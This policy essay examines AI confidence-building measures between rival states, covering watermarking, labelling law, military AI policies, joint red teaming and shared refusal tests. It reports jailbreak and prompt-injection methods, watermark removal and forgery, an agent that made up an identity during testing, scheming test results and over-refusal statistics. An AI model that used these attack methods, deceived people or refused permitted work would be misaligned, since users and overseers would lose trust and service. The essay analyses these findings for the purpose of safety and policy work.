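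*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping, Wen and colleagues, 2023) describes a text watermark simple enough to work through by hand. A language model writes one token, a word or piece of a word, at a time. Before each choice, the software uses the preceding token to split the vocabulary at random into "green" and "red" tokens, in this example in equal halves. It then raises the scores of the green tokens slightly, so the model picks them more often where several words would do. Someone who knows the splitting rule can later repeat the splits and count the green tokens to check for the watermark.

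In text without the watermark, each token has about a 50% chance of being green. A passage of 200 tokens should therefore contain about 100 green ones, with a standard deviation of √(200 × ½ × ½) = √50, or about 7. A count of 130 is z = (130 − 100) / √50 = 4.24 standard deviations above the average, which is strong evidence of a watermark. If someone then paraphrases the passage and the count drops to 110, z falls to (110 − 100) / √50 = 1.41, which is too low to be strong evidence, even though every idea in the passage may have come from a machine.

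| Passage | Green tokens | Expected without a watermark | z | Chance of a score this high without a watermark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens, as generated | 130 | 100 | 4.24 | about 1 in 90,000 |
| 200 tokens, paraphrased | 110 | 100 | 1.41 | about 1 in 13 |
| 1,600 tokens, paraphrased to the same degree | 880 | 800 | 4.00 | about 1 in 32,000 |

As the last row shows, paraphrased text can still be detected if it is long enough. A long propaganda article might remain detectable after rewording, but a two-paragraph forged order would not, and in a crisis the order may be more dangerous.

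Commercial systems now use a related method. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes a version of SynthID-Text, from Google DeepMind. It chooses between suitable words using a secret key and the preceding few words in place of a random number, rather than favouring a fixed half of the vocabulary at each step. The statistical limits are much the same. Short passages contain too little evidence, and computer code and factual statements leave little room for a watermark because often only one word is right.

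Shoker and colleagues acknowledged that watermarks can be removed. Paraphrasing defeats text watermarks, and JPEG compression can erase some image watermarks. Forging watermarks could do more harm between states than removing them. An attacker who works out a watermark's pattern can add it to authentic content, so a government could mark real footage of its own troops as AI-generated and then dismiss it as fake.

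Keeping the key secret makes forgery harder, but it also makes other people depend on whoever holds the key. Anthropic has opened its text detector to selected organisations, such as regulators, police, news media and independent researchers, but a foreign ministry in a rival state would probably have to take an American company's word for the result. The proceedings also suggest that a watermark can show who deployed a model, but Claude's cannot do this because it carries no information about the user.

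Small developers may be unable to afford content-labelling tools, and others may avoid them for fear of annoying customers. States often prefer methods that can't be traced to them, as in cyberattacks, and may value generative AI for the same reason. Someone running a downloaded model can also usually turn off its watermark.

The most practical suggestion in the proceedings is that states can commit, even unilaterally, to using these tools in their own diplomatic and security work. A state can sign its authentic material without any cooperation from forgers. If Ukraine had routinely signed its president's videos before 2022, the fake surrender message would have lacked a valid signature, and other governments could have checked this within minutes.

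### Labelling rules in late 2026

In 2023 labelling was mostly voluntary, and American companies had just promised the White House to work on labelling images and audio. The EU has since made labelling a legal duty, effective 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Safer and more transparent AI* (2026) explains that certain AI-generated content must carry machine-readable marks. Deepfakes need a visible label, as does text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text. Companies that break the rules risk fines on the same scale as those for unreported incidents. Generative systems on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking duty, according to *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* by the law firm White & Case.

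A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. Its drafters set a threshold of 200 tokens for text, roughly 150 words, because watermarking could harm the quality of shorter passages, according to an interview with one of the drafting chairs summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026). By 18 November, the European Commission had listed 266 signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Chinese computer maker Lenovo signed, but Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, which develop leading Chinese models, were not on the list.

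China's own labelling rules, in force since September 2025, require visible labels on some AI-generated content and hidden ones in file metadata. Both sides therefore accept the principle of labelling at home, which is more common ground than the workshop could have assumed. But these rules are consumer protections, and the EU act's military exemption also covers labelling. No public agreement commits Washington or Beijing to label what its armed forces or intelligence services produce.

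### Published procedures

Shoker and colleagues suggest that states unwilling to describe their systems could still disclose, in varying detail, how they approve them. A government could share its basic testing methods or the minimum standards a system must meet. It could reveal less by naming the officials who must approve a worrying capability, or by simply defining which capabilities need extra approval. A rival would then know that a junior officer cannot decide alone to field certain weapons, without learning how any of them work.

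The proceedings give the example of the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons, and say that it "does not satisfy all advocates" but adds some clarity. The 2023 revision requires these weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Certain autonomous weapons need approval from specified senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The directive exempts some categories from this review, such as certain defensive systems under human supervision, and lets the deputy secretary waive it for urgent military need.

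A reader in Beijing can learn from this who decides and when, but the standard they apply is much less clear. Shoker, who co-led the workshop, points out in a February 2026 essay that there is no consensus on what adequate human supervision of such weapons means in practice.

The essay is harsher about AI companies. Shoker argues that they have no coherent policies on military use, and that their published policies are vague and change often, which preserves "optionality" for their leaders. Shoker had given feedback on such policies inside OpenAI, but the essay draws only on public reporting, so it is better evidence of what outsiders can learn than of what the companies intended.

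When Shoker joined OpenAI in 2021, the company prohibited all military use. In January 2024, it removed the explicit ban on "military and warfare" from its usage policy but kept a ban on developing or using weapons. A spokesperson said the company still did not allow people to use its tools to harm others or develop weapons, but that some national security uses fitted its mission. Shoker thought the new wording gave few specifics.

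That wording came into question in February 2026, when Bloomberg reported that two Pentagon units were using OpenAI's openly available models in a trial of drone swarms. OpenAI replied that any such use would have to comply with its policy. Shoker objects that this doesn't settle whether the policy allows the use. Software that turns a commander's spoken words into digital instructions may or may not count as helping to build a weapon, depending on whether one looks at the model alone or at the whole system.

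The same month, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for "all lawful purposes", and OpenAI accepted that phrase. In its statement on the agreement, OpenAI ruled out using its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems". Shoker read "direct" as leaving room for the technology to play some other role in such systems. A week later, after a senior robotics manager had resigned over the agreement, OpenAI described its red lines more broadly as "no domestic surveillance and no autonomous weapons", in a statement quoted in *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about surveillance and autonomous weapons* (Goldman, 2026). OpenAI also said the agreement created a workable path for responsible national security uses. Goldman adds that the company had by then moved to clarify its restrictions.

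Anthropic's position was also conditional. According to Shoker, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was open to fully autonomous weapons for national defence in some cases, and his main objection was that current models were not reliable enough. By that reasoning, Anthropic could relax its limit as models improve.

A published rule is useful to a rival government if it helps that government predict conduct. A company's policy offers little help if the company can rewrite it between contracts and it can be interpreted in two ways for the same drone. The company may have good reasons to revise its policy, and OpenAI's later statement is easier to understand than its first. Directive 3000.09 is more useful to a rival because it names the officials and the stages of review. Where a contract allows all lawful uses, a rival has to look for the limits in the government's own rules, and the Pentagon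 can revise this directive without congressional approval.

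## Joint exercises, shared safety data and the obstacles to adoption

To address the problem of system cards that outsiders cannot check, the workshop proposed joint testing, mainly through collaborative red teaming. Red teaming began in the 1960s in American military simulations meant to anticipate Soviet threats, according to *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024). One team attacks, and another defends and repairs. To red-team a foundation model jointly, a developer gives access to outsiders, who write requests meant to draw out dangerous or false answers. Judges then decide which findings are real.

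Red teaming a language model differs from looking for flaws in ordinary software. A bank's programmers know that their login page should reject a wrong password, so a tester only has to find an input that gets past it. Nobody can write a similar specification for everything a language model can do. Shoker and colleagues therefore say that red teaming these models often means discovering capabilities, and that it takes little background in machine learning. Virologists and diplomats can take part, which makes it a good way to show officials what a model can do. But testers who find nothing have not shown that the model is harmless. And if testers from two rival states jointly discover that a model can help make a nerve agent, both teams gain that knowledge.

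### DEF CON and Locked Shields

Shoker and colleagues offered a public test of language models as an example to follow. The DEF CON hacker convention in Las Vegas hosted the test, with White House backing, days after the proceedings came out. Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* lists the developers whose models took part: Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI. Contestants had 50 minutes to attempt 21 tasks, according to *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security*. Michigan Public (2023) reported that they attacked the models with words instead of code.

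Tasks included making a model reveal a hidden credit card number and making it excuse abuses such as forced child labour. The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, list 2,244 participants and 17,469 conversations. Participants submitted 6,384 attempts, and the judges accepted 2,702.

The Washington Post's *Hackers Competed To Uncover AI Chatbots’ Weaknesses. Here’s What They Found* (2024) shows that contestants' success depended heavily on the task. Judges accepted 76% of attempts to produce faulty mathematics and 61% of attempts to produce false geography, but only 20% of attempts to get a model to excuse human rights violations. Telling a model to ignore its earlier instructions failed in all 580 tries. Asking a question that contained a false assumption worked much better. Qatar is not a significant iron producer, but when one contestant asked how its position as the world's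 biggest producer affected the world economy, the chatbot described the country's large reserves of high-quality ore.

The Qatar answer is probably the result most relevant to the workshop's concerns. An intelligence analyst who asked such a model why a neighbour was mobilising might have received several plausible reasons even if the neighbour was not mobilising.

The event was limited as a confidence-building measure between states, though. None of the 21 tasks was about weapons or military use. Mislove's *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (2023) explains that the organisers built the tasks around the risks in the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which concerns the rights of Americans. No Chinese developer took part. The organisers did not label the conversations by company, and some systems were research models with little safety training, while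 others had extra safety layers around the model. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reproduces the organisers' account of these problems. Outsiders could learn about chatbots in general from the results but could not check any one company's claims.

The following year's event came closer to that. Contestants used a testing tool built by the UK's AI institute to report flaws in a single model, according to CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024). The judges asked whether each flaw was important, whether the evidence supported it, and whether it violated the model's documentation, according to *To Err is AI* (2024). The last criterion treated the developer's documentation as a set of claims that outsiders could test. The judges also had to distinguish systematic flaws from single bad answers.

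The other example in the proceedings is Locked Shields, an annual cyber defence exercise that a NATO-affiliated centre runs with attacking and defending teams. In 2022, more than 2,000 experts from 32 countries attended. The exercise is good evidence that many governments can rehearse together every year, but they are mostly allies and partners, who need the least reassurance about one another.

### Tests by rival companies and by governments

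In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's public models. Both relaxed some external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through Anthropic's public API, so it did not need a copy of either model. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini.

OpenAI found that the Claude models matched or slightly outperformed its own best models at protecting secrets in their instructions. They did less well than o3 and o4-mini against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. On difficult factual questions without web access, the Claude models declined to answer as much as 70% of the time, whereas OpenAI's models answered more often and made more things up. Anthropic found no serious misalignment in any of the models, according to Techzine's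 *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025). But GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing than o3 to cooperate with misuse, including giving detailed instructions for making drugs.

Both companies warned against reading too much into the scores. Anthropic called the science of such tests "new and far from mature", as eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other’s AI* reports. OpenAI cautioned that one test gave Claude prompts that OpenAI's red teamers had already used to defeat the company's own models. Claude did well, as one would expect, because nobody had searched for Claude's own weak points.

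Governments have also tested models together. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how public bodies from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK examined AI agents, which are models that can use software tools to carry out a task. The same network had earlier tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025).

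In the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, the testers gave two unnamed models 156 tasks in each of nine languages. If a user asked for something malicious, the agent passed only by refusing. If the request was harmless but a file contained a hidden malicious instruction, the agent had to ignore the instruction without refusing the whole job. The larger model passed 46% of the time on average and the smaller one 23%. The best results in the network's previous exercise, which used ordinary conversation, had been about 99%.

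The scores are low partly because the agents had limited ability. In English, they were unable to complete about 30% of the harmless tasks. Some also identified the setting as artificial. One created a false identity and used it to apply for a social security number, while advising that such simulations be used responsibly.

The testers' difficulty with grading matters more for confidence-building than the scores do. They used two other models as automatic judges, which disagreed with the human graders in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the judge and the language. The human graders also disagreed with each other, for example over whether sending a patient's data to a doctor without anonymising it was harmful. Two rival governments could therefore run the same test on the same model and, in good faith, publish different results. Agreeing on the grading beforehand would be a large part of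 any joint test between them.

A separate, UK-led part of the exercise ran hacking tests on two openly available models to learn which details of the set-up changed the results. Neither the United States nor China is listed as a participant in the exercise.

### What a table-top exercise would teach

In a table-top exercise, people talk through how they would respond to an imagined crisis. Suppose two invented states, Arvia and Belmar, dispute a strait, and Arvia is holding an announced naval exercise. Belmar's navy uses a language model to summarise intelligence. The model mixes up an old planning document with this week's reports and writes that the exercise will end in a blockade.

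The organisers put the teams in separate rooms. Belmar's team sees only the summary and puts its coastal missile crews on alert. Arvia's team learns of the alert but not the reason for it, and sends its warships out of port to make them harder to hit. Belmar's team takes this as the start of the blockade. The organisers then allow one message. Belmar's team wants to ask about the blockade, but asking would reveal that it has been reading Arvia's military papers. If asked, Arvia's team would have to prove that no blockade order exists.

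Afterwards, the organisers show everyone both sets of information. Belmar's officials learn that nobody on their side was responsible for checking the summary against the original documents before the alert. They also learn that Arvia reads a missile alert as preparation for an attack, whatever the reason for the alert. Arvia's officials discover that moving ships to safety can look just like a blockade, so they may want to announce such moves. Both sides find that they need an agreed way to ask about a suspected error without revealing a source, which a hotline alone would not provide.

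One risk of joint exercises is that a team can learn how far it could push the other side before provoking a reaction. Governments that worry about this will tell their participants to hide how they would really respond. Shoker and colleagues accept that even simulations are hard to organise when trust is low. They suggest that rivals could hold them in "track 2" talks, which are unofficial meetings, often between academics and former officials. These participants can speak more freely, but they may not know current procedures.

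The proceedings suggest two hosts for joint exercises. The NATO-affiliated centre that runs Locked Shields could add foundation models to that exercise, and UNIDIR could run a red-teaming exercise linked to the UN talks on autonomous weapons. UNIDIR looks like the better host for exercises between rivals, since Russia and China are unlikely to rehearse their crisis decisions at a centre tied to NATO. Puscas also recommends table-top exercises on concrete scenarios in her 2024 study for UNIDIR. Neither the United States nor China appears to have announced a joint table-top exercise on AI.

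### Shared tests of what a model refuses

The last of the six measures is for companies to share data on refusals, which are cases where a model declines to answer on safety or ethical grounds. Several companies could give their models the same dangerous requests and count how many each model refuses. The test also needs harmless requests that look similar, because a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score on the dangerous ones.

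Suppose two models are each given 500 dangerous requests and 500 harmless ones. The first refuses 475 of the dangerous requests (95%) and 25 of the harmless ones (5%). The second refuses 490 of the dangerous requests (98%) but also 200 of the harmless ones (40%). The second model looks safer if only the dangerous requests are counted, but a chemistry teacher would soon stop using it and might switch to one with no safeguards.

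Small companies would gain most from shared safety data, because they often cannot pay outside experts in biology or chemistry to write and grade test requests, as large developers can. Reddie and colleagues expect shared data to "lift the floor" of safety across the industry. This would help limit proliferation, since someone looking for help with a weapon will go to whichever model refuses least. The DEF CON organisers suggested that developers could use the event's published conversations to measure refusals, though these are less useful for weapons requests because the event had no weapons tasks.

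If one company's testers collected the requests in a shared test set while attacking their own model, the set will tend to make other companies' models look better than they are, as OpenAI's test did with Claude. Developers could also train their models on the set until the models refuse every request in it but still answer the same requests when they are reworded. It would help if several companies contributed requests and a third party kept some of them secret.

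Another obstacle is the US International Traffic in Arms Regulations, which restrict what Americans may tell foreigners about technologies on the government's munitions list, some of which also have civilian uses. According to Shoker and colleagues, many developers avoid the problem by testing only with information that the rules do not control. A set of test questions that American and Chinese companies could lawfully share would therefore probably omit some of the most dangerous ones.

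Refusals also cover only known hazards. If a model helped a user design an unknown toxic compound, the request would not be on any list. In 2023 Shoker and colleagues did not know whether models would make such discoveries, and they argued for testing data sharing early, while the information was still public and the risk low. That was good advice, but it applies less as models do more original science.

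### Whether safety can be shared without performance

The workshop's premise is that rivals can share safety work without giving away their work on performance. This depends on safety and performance being "two different research streams". Shoker and colleagues point out that a model can become more capable with little change in how safe it is.

This is true, but safety work can still change a model's performance. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and training favours the kind they prefer. The proceedings mention this method among the reasons public models tend to be safer than the base models they are built on. OpenAI also used it to make models better at following instructions, which is much of what makes them useful.

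Reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in writing before it answers, is a more recent case. OpenAI concluded from the 2025 exchange that reasoning improves both capability and safety. In one test, a user asked Claude Opus 4 for a poem whose first letters would spell out a secret password. The model identified the conflict with its instructions in its written reasoning and offered a poem about mushrooms instead. Reasoning also helps with mathematics and programming, so a company that taught a rival how to train it for safety would probably improve the rival's performance too. The safety benefit is not uniform, since Opus 4 did worse on OpenAI's tests for scheming with reasoning switched on.

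Greater capability can also create new safety problems. In 2024 Anthropic found that models able to handle longer conversations were vulnerable to a new attack called "many-shot jailbreaking", The Washington Post reported. A developer that warned others about the attack would also reveal something about its model's capabilities.

The premise therefore seems sound for tests but weak for training methods. A list of requests that a model should refuse does little to help a competitor build a stronger model. The proceedings mostly propose sharing this kind of material, so the objection does not rule out the measure, but the general claim that the streams of research are separate is too strong.

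### Three obstacles

Workshop participants named three obstacles to adopting the measures. One is that diplomats know less than engineers about what the technology can do. Officials cannot reassure a foreign counterpart about a capability they do not know their own country has. The participants wanted more frank meetings between the two groups, but these had been sporadic and depended on volunteers. The government testing bodies partly remedy this by giving some foreign ministries technical staff to ask.

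Another obstacle is that nobody has agreed to run the measures. Incident sharing, for example, needs money, staff to check reports and a third party that everyone trusts. Participants suggested new offices in national governments, such as in the White House science office, or new international institutions. Two of the breakout groups independently brought up an "IAEA for AI", after the International Atomic Energy Agency. The proceedings call this analogy "potentially problematic" without explaining why. One likely reason is that inspectors can measure and seal nuclear material but not a model's files. Another likely reason is that the IAEA's full inspections apply to states without nuclear weapons, while the nuclear powers accept much less, so an AI agency on the same pattern would inspect the leading AI countries least.

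Incentives are the third obstacle. Participants proposed that states accepting monitoring get access first to shared testing facilities and later to data and subsidies. Shoker and colleagues concede that this may not be enough for countries that already have plenty of data, such as the United States and China. Some governments may also think the measures would put them at a disadvantage, which could make intrusive monitoring politically impossible in the near term. The offer would mostly attract countries with little AI development of their own, rather than the rivals whose misunderstandings participants feared.

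Another obstacle, which the lead authors acknowledged, was that all six measures still lacked a roadmap. Without a named office and a deadline, an official who supports a hotline has no concrete proposal to approve.

Puscas's UNIDIR study gives some idea of what governments would accept. In late May 2024, delegates from all the UN's regional groups scored a list of possible measures from 1 to 4, once for political acceptability and once for likely impact. These are some of the average scores:

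| Measure | Acceptability | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| Commit publicly to a national AI strategy | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| Unofficial exchanges between scientists, for example on red teaming | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Publish good practice on testing AI | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Regular military talks about scenarios that could escalate | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Agree on principles for particular high-risk uses | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| Create a new international mechanism for AI safety | 2.8 | 3.1 |
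| Create a UN expert group on confidence-building measures for AI | 2.5 | 2.7 |

The delegates favored dialogue and publishing, and were least keen on new institutions. Puscas thinks some feared duplicating existing work or lacked the staff to attend more meetings. One view at the workshop was that states should avoid "the proliferation of non-proliferation discussions". This is encouraging for joint exercises but discouraging for an AI equivalent of the IAEA. It is weak evidence about the great powers, however, because the discussion was confidential and readers cannot tell how American or Chinese delegates voted, or whether any were there.

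### Do voluntary measures achieve anything?

A government can adopt all six measures and still deploy whatever it likes. Like the US-China channel, the measures are meant to reduce misunderstanding, not capability. If Belmar learns in time that there is no blockade, both states avoid a war without giving up any ships or missiles. The measures help only where neither side wants a conflict. Against a government that is planning an attack, they are useless and may even help it to deceive its victim.

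The evidence that confidence-building measures work comes from other fields, and Puscas's review finds it mixed. American and Soviet leaders used their hotline during the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973, so they evidently found it useful, although nobody can show what would have happened without it. States that abruptly stopped long-standing voluntary nuclear reporting met stern political reactions, which suggests that a voluntary practice can become an expectation. Declarations under the Biological Weapons Convention have done worse. Some states file nothing, and others make mistakes because officials are short of time or agencies fail to coordinate. Such errors can create the suspicion that the declarations were supposed to remove. In outer space, talks between governments stalled, and companies began to define good practice themselves to protect their investments.

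AI has so far followed a similar course to space. Companies tested each other's models before the American and Chinese governments had agreed even to exchange warnings, and those tests found faults. But there is no public case yet of an AI confidence-building measure changing what one government believed about another during a crisis.
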